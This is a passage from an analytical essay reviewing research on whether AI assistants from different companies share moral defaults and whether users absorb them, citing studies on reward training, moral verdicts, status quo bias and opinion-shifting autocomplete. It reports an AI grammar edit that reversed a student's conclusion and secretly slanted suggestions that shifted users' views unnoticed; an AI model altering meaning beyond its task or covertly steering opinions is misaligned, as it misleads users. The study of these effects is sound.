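Vicuna's developers started with Meta's base model, which was nearly as critical as human reviewers, and trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The resulting model was much closer to OpenAI's assistants. Copying ChatGPT's answers probably explains some of the change, but training on cheerful sample answers written by people might have had the same effect.

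Links between models can be hard to see from outside. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. One model may derive from the other, or both may derive from the same earlier model, but this is a guess. Jiang and colleagues say that training on other models' outputs or on shared data sources might explain the similarities they found, but they tested neither explanation.

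### How ratings narrow the answers

After training on sample answers, a developer usually trains the model further on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and the assistant then trains to produce answers with high rewards. To stop it from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. (In practice this is the model after training on sample answers, but the base model serves for illustration.)

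Training therefore aims for the highest value of:

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / base probability)

Here β is the penalty weight, and both averages are over the answers the new model gives. At the best point, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This means that reward − β × log(new probability / base probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

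new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and A's reward exceeds B's by twice the penalty weight. Training multiplies A's probability relative to B's by exp(2), or about 7.4. The unscaled values are 4.43 for A and 0.40 for B, so the trained model gives A about 92% of the time and B about 8%.

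Under the formula, answers narrow toward the most common one only if raters, or the reward model, score it higher. If the rewards were equal, the split would stay at 60 to 40, and if B had the advantage, B would rise to 83%. The common answer may well score higher, since familiar text is easy to read and seldom offends anyone.

Even when ratings narrow the answers each model gives, they can make two companies' assistants more alike or less alike, depending on whether the companies' raters have the same tastes. Suppose the first company's base model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the second company's gives A 40% and B 60%. One answer drawn from each model would match 48% of the time. If both companies' raters favour A by twice the penalty weight, A rises to 92% in the first model and 83% in the second, and the answers match 78% of the time. If the second company's raters favour B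 by the same margin instead, its model gives A 8% of the time, and the answers match 15% of the time.

Small majorities among raters can have large effects on a model's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into rewards, an answer that 60% of raters prefer gets a reward about 0.41 higher than its rival. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving the majority's choice 98% of the time and the answer preferred by the other 40% only 2% of the time. Actual training rarely reaches this theoretical optimum, so these figures illustrate a tendency rather than predict real results.

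The book reviews fit this account. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on ratings, wrote much more positive reviews than Vicuna, which wasn't. Wu and colleagues suspect that raters' preference for positive text carried over to tasks where it wasn't appropriate. Meta's and OpenAI's assistants both became more positive, as they would if their raters had similar tastes. But Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were also trained on different sample answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

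Narrowing can also be useful. In the same study, models' solutions to programming problems were more alike than human solutions, but they were more often correct and ran faster.

Jiang and colleagues found another way that ratings could narrow answers. They had 25 people rate each response and compared the average with scores from reward models and other automated judges. The scores matched human ratings less well when people liked several answers about equally or disagreed about them. A reward model might therefore score one answer well above another that people like just as much, and training would then enlarge the gap. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because nearly tied answers are harder for any judge to rank. The study didn't train assistants on these scores, so their effect on finished products is conjecture.

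The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the studies above measured how much companies' rater pools or their raters' tastes overlap. Companies could hire raters from the same contractors, give them similar instructions or employ people with similar backgrounds. Any of these would push different models in the same direction.

### Similar written rules

Companies also write down how their assistants should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Documents like these can guide the people who write sample answers, the human raters, and the automated judges that replace some of them.

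In the formula, a rule raises the reward of some answers. If two companies both tell their judges to prefer a balanced answer on a contested question, their models will move toward balanced answers even if the judges have nothing else in common. Companies are likely to adopt similar rules because they face many of the same journalists, lawmakers and business customers. Standards also pass easily between organisations. For example, one of the scoring guides that Jiang and colleagues gave their automated judges was "helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty", which came from researchers at Anthropic.

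Of the four proposed causes, this one has the least evidence linking it to similar answers. A good test would be to train copies of one base model under different companies' rules, keep everything else the same, and measure how much their answers differ.

### How much sameness comes before post-training?

Fortier and colleagues argue that post-training mostly reveals sameness already in the base model. They studied OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released versions from each stage of post-training. For each version, they collected 50 answers to each of the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind* and measured how similar the answers to the same question were.

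| Model | After sample answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Answers were already quite similar after the first stage, before any ratings. The questions with the most uniform answers at that point were mostly the same as those at the end. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the later stages made answers only modestly more similar. That seems fair for OLMo but less so for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 on this scale, and the Tülu models were close to that level after the first stage. Most of their rise above that level came during preference training.

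The table can't show what was there before the first stage, so Fortier and colleagues also post-trained Llama 3.1 8B themselves. They used 950 general sample answers plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. These taught the model the format of a metaphor without supplying an image for time or doubt. Even so, the most common image made up 39% of the metaphors on a topic, on average. (Claude helped to write the 30 examples, so a little of its taste may have come with them.)

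Next they added one metaphor for each test topic. If it was already the model's most common metaphor for that topic, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. If it was an odd one, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't start using it. They conclude that sample answers can amplify a common metaphor but not introduce a new one. Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion, because five to seven copies of an odd metaphor, less than 1% of the training examples, were enough for the model to learn it. A phrase that one popular assistant has repeated across thousands of sample answers could easily pass that threshold.

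*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared seven base models with their post-trained versions by having each model continue real conversations in the role of the human user. On a scale where 1 means that two collections of text are indistinguishable, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against what people had written. The post-trained versions scored substantially lower, and in every pair the post-trained model's continuations of Reddit conversations were less varied than the base model's.

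Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. The chance that it produces a given sentence is the average of the chances that each possible speaker would say it, weighted by how likely that speaker is given the text so far. Post-training replaces this mixture with the single voice of an assistant. Comparing how well the two kinds of model imitate users somewhat favours base models, since assistants are trained to answer users and imitating them is an unfamiliar task.

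The two findings are compatible if the opening text determines who seems to be speaking. Almost anyone could be speaking after half a Reddit conversation, but the speaker after "Sure! Happy to help" is probably somebody obliging who uses a well-known image. When Fortier and colleagues left out that opening, the base models' metaphors were much more varied, and one compared time to a rubber band. Base models may therefore be able to produce both varied metaphors and the cliché, and post-training may favor the kind of speaker who uses the cliché.

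This would explain why assistants from different companies give similar answers if the companies all selected nearly the same voice from similar mixtures. Neither study tested whether they do. The stage-by-stage figures and the conversation experiments both measure variety within one model, and two models can each have little variety without being similar to each other, as the example with opposite raters showed.

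The findings suggest that a company can't rely on a few more varied sample answers to diversify its assistant's replies, because training may strengthen the answers its base model already gives most often. Changing how the company uses the base model looks more promising. Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model choose among them without editing, which kept nearly all of the base model's variety. However, the task was to imitate users rather than give advice, and the variety could disappear if every company's post-trained model chose the same kinds of reply.

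### Metaphors, facts and moral views

Assistants can give similar creative or factual answers without expressing similar moral views. Two assistants could both call time a river and make the same mistakes about chemistry, but disagree about whether Ruth owes her father anything. They could also write quite different metaphors and both fail to consider what Ruth owes him.

Companies have little reason to care which metaphor an assistant uses for time, but strong reasons to care what it says about abortion or euthanasia. Their rules and ratings therefore probably shape moral answers more than metaphors. This could make moral answers more alike than metaphors if the companies want the same things, or less alike if they don't.

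Embeddings are also a poor tool for measuring moral similarity. Suppose two assistants give Ruth the same page of advice about stairs, medication and home visits, but one adds a sentence saying that she owes her father care in return for raising her. The two pages would probably score as nearly identical, although that sentence might matter more to Ruth than the rest of the page. Researchers need to compare the verdicts and reasons themselves.

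## Whether assistants share moral defaults

Whether two assistants that agree on 90% of moral questions are unusually alike depends on how much people disagree about those questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers and one is obvious, as when someone asks whether it's wrong to steal a neighbour's bicycle. Two models that each give the obvious answer 95% of the time, and depart from it independently, will agree on about 90% of the questions. If people instead split evenly on every question, two people picked at random would agree half the time, so two models that agreed 90% of the time would be much more alike than two people are.

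### Choosing a baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any finding of excess agreement depends on a baseline that the researcher has to choose. One common baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If two models are each right 75% of the time on two-option questions, they should both be right on about 56% of them and both wrong on about 6%, so they should agree on 62.5%. But if both models always get the easy half of the questions right and guess at random on the hard half, each is still right 75% of the time, and they agree on 75% of the questions even though their guesses are independent.

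Jo and colleagues took the two sources of quiz answers that Kim and colleagues had used and tested how much differences in question difficulty matter. When they accounted for these differences, the correlation between models shrank a great deal and became slightly negative for some pairs. That suggests much less monoculture than earlier work had found.

Their other experiment makes this reading less certain. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, because the method attributes a mistake that every model in a study makes to the difficulty of the question. The correlation returned as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation fits the quiz data.

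More data alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. The proof gives each question a hidden type that fixes every model's answer to it. Once the type is known, one model's answer adds no information about another's, so the models count as independent however often they agree.

Moral questions have no answer key for estimating their difficulty, but researchers can compare how often models agree with how often people do. If a share *p* of people give one of two answers, two people picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 82% when people split 90 to 10, and 50% when they split evenly. Premise 1 requires the same comparison. Jo and colleagues point out that researchers must choose which people to use as the baseline. Two of the main studies of moral advice use users of one Reddit forum.

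### Verdicts on everyday quarrels

On the forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and readers say who was at fault. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models and asked for a verdict and a paragraph of reasons. In one post, the writer had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the writer, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 didn't, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both sisters. (The researchers picked this post partly because it divided the models, so it isn't typical.)

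The table shows how often each model blamed only one side. The remaining verdicts blamed both sides or neither, or asked for more information.

| Who judged | Only the other person at fault | Only the writer at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76.4% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% |
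| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% |

Llama 2 blamed the writer so often that its verdicts can hardly have depended on the details, so the disagreements between the stronger models are more informative. Sachdeva and van Nuenen scored agreement from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.31 with GPT-3.5 and about the same with Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, while GPT-3.5 scored only 0.13 with Claude Haiku and 0.14 with PaLM 2. Repeated runs of a single model agreed much more closely, at 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Claude Haiku. The models therefore differed in how they tended to judge, and random variation can't explain most of their disagreement.

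A user would see more agreement between the models than these scores suggest. Suppose two models each clear the writer in 80% of posts and blame the writer in the other 20%. They would agree on 68% of posts by chance, and a score of 0.34 would mean that they agreed on about 79%. The scores also don't show whether two models disagree more than two readers of the forum would, and all seven models are now years out of date.

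*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used later posts from the same forum and tested ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama. A model first rewrote the posts as ordinary requests for advice, which left 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human verdicts each. The researchers put each dilemma to each model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of model and human verdicts that found the conduct acceptable. The best single models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the GPT models' gap rose to about 34 points, since even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

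The researchers also pooled the ten models into a council. If the models' departures from human opinion had been independent and about equally large, pooling should have cut the gap by roughly two thirds. It was still 22 points, so the models seem to have leaned the same way on many dilemmas. This inference is rough, because several models came from the same company and small samples of verdicts would leave some gap in any case. Still, it suggests that asking ten models is a poor substitute for asking ten people.

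### The reasons behind the verdicts

The models in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* drew most of their reasons from ten values. Nine of those were also in people's top ten, but the models relied on them much more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's, care for 12.7% and 3.9%, and well-being for 10.9% and 2.2%. The models neglected other values, including inclusivity, convenience and communication.

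Part of this difference may come from comparing a handful of models with thousands of forum users. Any single person who answered all 1,618 dilemmas would probably rely on a few favourite values too, so the figures don't show that an assistant is a narrower adviser than Ruth's aunt or her priest. But Ruth, Daniel and Amal have different aunts, and if all three ask an assistant instead, they lose the variety between their advisers. Comparing the models with a crowd is therefore appropriate for premise 1.

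Sachdeva and van Nuenen found a similar pattern when they sorted the reasons in their study into six themes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku drew on much the same mix of themes, even though GPT-3.5 often disagreed with Claude Haiku about who was to blame. Models tended to mention feelings and relational obligation less often than the posts did. A child's duty to a parent is a relational obligation, so this is some evidence for the kind of omission in Ruth's answer. PaLM 2 was an exception and relied on relational obligation more than the other models.

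Instructions can broaden the reasons a model gives. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* introduced Dynamic Moral Profiling, a method that counts how often people invoke each of 60 values on a given topic. It then randomly draws a profile of values, favoring the common ones, and prompts the model to reason from that profile. The method improved the match with human judgments by 64.3% and increased the variety of values by 13.1%, so the models could evidently use more values than they did by default. However, the method requires collecting human reasons on each topic first. The smaller gain in variety also suggests that broadening a model's reasons may be harder than matching the spread of human verdicts.

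### Story morals in 14 languages

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models what lesson a story teaches. They used plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, with every summary available in all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each combination of story and language, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models then did the same task, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

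Nearly all the models gave morals that varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and in 7 of Gemini's. Only two small models varied more than people did, and their morals matched the human ones poorly.

The morals people gave for the same story differed little by language. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.42 across languages and only 0.011 higher within a language, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the variety came from individuals, so the models mainly lacked the ordinary disagreement among readers rather than cultural differences.

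GPT-4o and Gemini also wrote morals that were closer to human-written ones than the human-written ones were to one another. This can happen when a model's answer lies near the middle of the human range. If three readers' morals sat at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, they would be 6.7 apart on average, but a moral at 5 would be only 3.3 from them on average. Each reader would find that moral fairly agreeable. In a survey with more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones.

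The cross-language comparison is between each model's own answers, so it doesn't directly show that different companies' models agree. But if two models' answers are both close to the middle of the same human answers, they will also be close to each other.

### The same question in another language

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether a model's moral answers change with the language of the question. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using questions from two large international surveys. The model answered each question ten times in each language used for the surveys.

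The answers did change, but they didn't track the views of the people who speak each language. They matched national opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues divide countries into WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD groups. The two groups were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while countries within each group were about as far apart or slightly further apart.

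The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare-dodging in almost every language. On abortion, divorce and euthanasia, its answers stayed close to the range typical of WEIRD countries. Its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's answers did. The same model may therefore give Korean and Portuguese speakers different answers, but the difference may have little to do with what Koreans and Portuguese believe.

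*Which Humans?* by Atari and colleagues (2023) and other earlier studies found that models reflect the values of WEIRD societies. Vicario and colleagues note that nearly all of this evidence came from questions in English. Their own results suggest that translating the questions doesn't remove this bias, at least for one small model.

### Which topics come up

People can disagree about a policy only if they have heard of it. Peter, Simperl and Devlin's *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) examines which solutions AI models suggest for climate change. They asked base and post-trained versions of eight open model families to describe the best or most promising solution in one sentence. They used 64 wordings of the question, repeated each one 50 times, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

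Post-training narrowed the range of topics the models raised. Renewable energy gained most, with odds of a mention about 45 times higher in the large post-trained models than in the base models. Odds are the chance of a mention divided by the chance of no mention, so if a base model raised the topic in 10% of its answers, the post-trained model would raise it in about 83%. Social and political change and alternatives to the current economic system came up much less often.

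Peter and colleagues repeated the exercise for poverty and homelessness. Post-training multiplied the odds of mentioning universal basic income by about 27 and those of mentioning worker retraining by 11, and it divided the odds of mentioning landlord reform by about 22. The models favoured a short list of ideas. Some of these, such as universal basic income, were fairly bold, so the models weren't simply choosing the least controversial options.

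Four newer models, from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, mostly favoured the same climate topics. For some wordings of the prompt, they mentioned a popular topic in every answer or an unpopular one in none. But they brought up nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the earlier models did, so the favoured topics can change from one generation of models to the next.

The format of the question probably exaggerates the omissions. One sentence has room for only one or two ideas, and a full page of advice might well include some of the missing topics. The prompts also asked for something "concrete", which favours proposals such as wind farms over a new economic order. The omissions were also measured against what base models mention, rather than what people do. Peter and colleagues observe that public discussion of climate change already favours technical fixes, so a user who asked a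 friend might hear about solar panels too.

Wright and colleagues (2026), whom Peter and colleagues cite, compared the claims that 27 models made about 155 topics with the results of a basic web search. The models' claims were significantly less varied than the search results, although newer models made more varied claims than older ones. This supports premise 1 fairly directly for factual claims, since many people used a search engine before they had an assistant. It is weaker evidence about moral considerations, and a person who reads only the top search result may not see much variety either.

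### Existing policies and new ones

The clearest evidence that several companies' assistants share a default comes from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Wynes, Shah and Milardović, 2026), which found that they tend to favor existing arrangements. *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (ScholarPeer, 2026) describes one of the study's scenarios, in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would cut their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

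The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, each of which set emissions reductions against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots. The chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new, so in at least 36 of every 100 pairs the advice depended on which option was already in place.

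Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the bias appeared whether the existing policy helped or harmed the climate. It also gives the result as "7.5 times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio. The probability of support roughly doubled.

The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the advice, according to ScholarPeer, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same bias. The low figure means that a user would have gained little by switching to another of the six chatbots. It doesn't mean that the other 93.8% was common to all of them, since some of it came from the scenarios and some from chance.

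*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. Models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing, even when acting might help more people, as PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports. Their bias might therefore be more than the ordinary human preference for existing arrangements. Unlike the people in the study, models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice even when the question's meaning stayed the same.

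A default toward leaving things as they are can produce different verdicts for different users. The climate study didn't cover family matters, but if the same bias extends to them, someone whose father already lives in the spare room would hear reasons to keep him there, and someone whose father lives in a care home would hear reasons to leave him there.

However, the researchers saw no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes and home heating. About 40% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, which Anthropocene Magazine describes as roughly in line with current norms.

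### Differences and unstable answers

Other research counts against premise 1, or at least against some of the evidence for it. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of elected members of parliament. The models agreed most with members on the left and less with those further right. He then asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referenda, and the leftward lean in the questionnaire didn't predict their votes.

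Two of the nine models voted No in 83% to 94% of the referenda and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This looks like the same preference for existing arrangements, but it also suggests that the preference is much stronger in some models than in others. The votes were also inconsistent across Switzerland's four national languages.

Barmettler compared questionnaires with votes, rather than with conversations in which someone wants advice. His result still gives reason to be cautious about questionnaire evidence, including the survey items that Vicario and colleagues used. If a model rates divorce 8 out of 10 for justifiability, its advice to a user whose marriage is failing may not reflect a similar view.

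An assistant can also answer the same question differently from one chat to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites an audit of three chatbots by Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) that used prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, the accuracy of the answers varied between new chats. Similar variation in moral advice could give two users of one assistant different advice by chance, but moral verdicts probably vary less, since GPT-4 and Claude Haiku rarely changed theirs on the Reddit posts.

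Assistants can also change over time without becoming less alike or giving users more choice, if they drift in the same direction. The same paper cites Nogueira and colleagues (2026), who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right and more hedging.

There is little evidence on how moral defaults differ between assistants from different countries. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite work by Buyl and colleagues (2024) suggesting that models tend to reflect the ideology of their creators. If so, a user might find more variety by trying an assistant whose developer has a different outlook, perhaps a developer in another country.

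### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is only partly true of verdicts. Leading models will mostly agree about a quarrel in which one side is plainly at fault, as people would. On contested cases they seem to share some leanings, but two assistants may still disagree.

The case that assistants share moral defaults is stronger for their reasons than for their verdicts. Models from several companies rely on the same few popular values, and they can do so even when their verdicts differ. Daniel might therefore get a different verdict from a second assistant, based on the same considerations he had already read.

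On questions of public policy, models from different companies lean the same way on the agenda, meaning which topics and options come up at all, but this may not be true of private questions. To test this directly, researchers could put questions like Ruth's to several current assistants and to the friends, relatives and clergy whom people would otherwise ask, then record what each leaves out. None of the studies above did this, so it is still unknown whether assistants omit the same things from personal advice, and do so more than people would.

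## Whether users take over the defaults

An assistant can leave filial debt out of its answer without changing what Ruth believes. She might use its advice on stairs and medication and still think that she owes her father care. Premise 2 holds only if her own judgment or writing moves toward the default.

That could happen in four ways:

- *Suggested sentences:* Ruth emails her brother about their father and accepts the assistant's ending for one of her sentences.
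- *Advice:* she does what the assistant recommends.
- *Lists of considerations:* she decides for herself, but weighs only what the assistant mentioned.
- *Other people's text:* she reads messages and articles that other people wrote with an assistant's help.

Experiments have found that suggested sentences and advice can change the opinions people report shortly afterwards. Most of the evidence on lists of considerations and other people's text concerns what people write, which may differ from what they think.

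How much each of these matters depends on what people use assistants for. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, describe writing, editing and generating ideas as the most common uses, citing a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, reports that use has grown especially fast outside work. Requests for moral advice could be numerous even if they are a small share of the total. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about a problem like Ruth's, that would be 12 million people a week. Counting such requests would also miss Ruth's email to her brother, which looks like ordinary help with writing.

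### Suggested sentences

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges rated the opinion in each sentence, and participants gave their own view in a survey afterward.

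Participants who wrote with a model were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue the model's side in a given sentence. Their posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations and their survey answers by about 0.2. If opinions follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the unaided group to about its 58th percentile, and a shift of 0.5 to about its 69th. In the survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. Because the posts shifted more than the survey answers, measuring only the posts would have overstated how much people changed their minds.

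Laziness explains only part of the effect. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, but posts by those who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 standard deviations. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose opinion the model supported, and 30% of those it contradicted, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had believed before they started. The answers differed somewhat depending on which model people had used, so looking back may not help someone notice that their opinion has changed.

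The experiment tested a much stronger push than an ordinary assistant is likely to give. In early trials, GPT-3 tended to adopt the writer's opinion when the writer argued strongly against the view it had been instructed to favor. To prevent this, the researchers had their software repeat the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. They also chose a topic on which they expected few people to have firm views.

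Some of the same researchers then tested more contentious topics in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), which reported two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and was published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the model's position, and most were unaware of it. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a secondary source from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

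*Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, from Digital Watch, reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than reading prepared arguments did, so new information doesn't fully explain these shifts. One possible explanation is that people partly infer what they think from what they have just said. Someone who has written a sentence against the death penalty, even with help, may then feel more opposed to it. This would fit the earlier experiment, where the model's influence appeared in the first sentence and didn't build up as people read more of its arguments.

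### When the text changes but the opinion may not

AI assistance can also change how people write without changing what they think. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks connected to their own cultures. When a Western-centric model offered suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved toward Western styles, and the Americans gained more in efficiency. This is evidence about expression rather than belief, because an Indian writer can borrow an American way of describing a festival and still feel the same about it. But it does suggest that a shared default places a greater burden on people who start further from it.

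To see whether help from a model changes the position an essay takes, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers classed the 28 who generated less than 40% of their text with the model as light users, and the other 27 as heavy users. Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than those of people who wrote alone.

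But the study randomized only access to the model, and participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more likely to write a neutral essay and also more willing to let the model write it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as people who wrote alone, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34%. If the difference arose only because undecided people chose to use the model heavily, there would be no increase.

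A neutral essay also doesn't show that its author has become neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues take the result to mean that these essays failed to convey what people thought. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. So some people may knowingly put their names to text that doesn't quite represent them.

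A second part of the study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes that all tended in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the comparison.

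Examples like this show that a model can change an argument while supposedly correcting it, but not how often this happens. The study measured the overall shift with embeddings, which don't separate changes in meaning from changes in style. The students also never saw the models' versions, and might well have restored their original conclusions if they had.

### Following moral advice

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it gave contradictory answers. They then showed each participant in an online experiment one of six answers. The experiment was about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person.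 In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a stranger into its path.

The advice influenced judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed which side had the majority. It had nearly the same effect whether participants believed it came from ChatGPT or from a human moral advisor. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But the judgments they said they would have made also depended on the advice they had received, so many of them must have been mistaken. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

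In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the same researchers (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT's ability to argue explains its influence. They gave 1,269 participants advice about the bridge version, with or without an argument. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

| Advice attributed to | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
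|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| A moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| A moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no statistically detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are unpleasant and that people welcome any advice that gets them out of one. This complicates the argument about monoculture, because assistants resemble one another more in their reasons than in their verdicts, and people here adopted the verdict whether or not a reason came with it. Someone like Ruth might follow a recommendation to take her father in while keeping her own reason for doing so.

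These experiments may also overstate the effect on ordinary users. Neither included a group that received no advice. The 2023 experiment recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could identify both the advice and its source. This removed many people who hadn't paid attention to the advice and were therefore unlikely to have followed it.

Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included a comparison group that received no advice. Of these 111 people in Japan, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people received advice written by GPT-4 on one of four tasks, two of which were the trolley problems. The advice changed judgments about diverting the trolley but had no detectable effect on judgments about pushing the stranger, even though advice had easily influenced the American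 participants on that problem.

Ikeda suggests that advice has less effect on judgments based on negative emotions, such as horror at pushing someone to their death. But the American participants presumably felt that horror too. The results may differ partly because Ikeda seems to have kept all participants in the analysis, including inattentive ones. Ikeda also found that people who have trouble making decisions and tend to reconsider them were easier to influence, whereas trust in AI made no difference. If that holds more widely, advice may have the most influence on the people most likely to ask for it.

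Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT no longer recommends either option when it recognises the trolley problem. A user who asks about it therefore gets no verdict to follow, although the assistant still selects which considerations to present.

### Adopting the assistant's considerations

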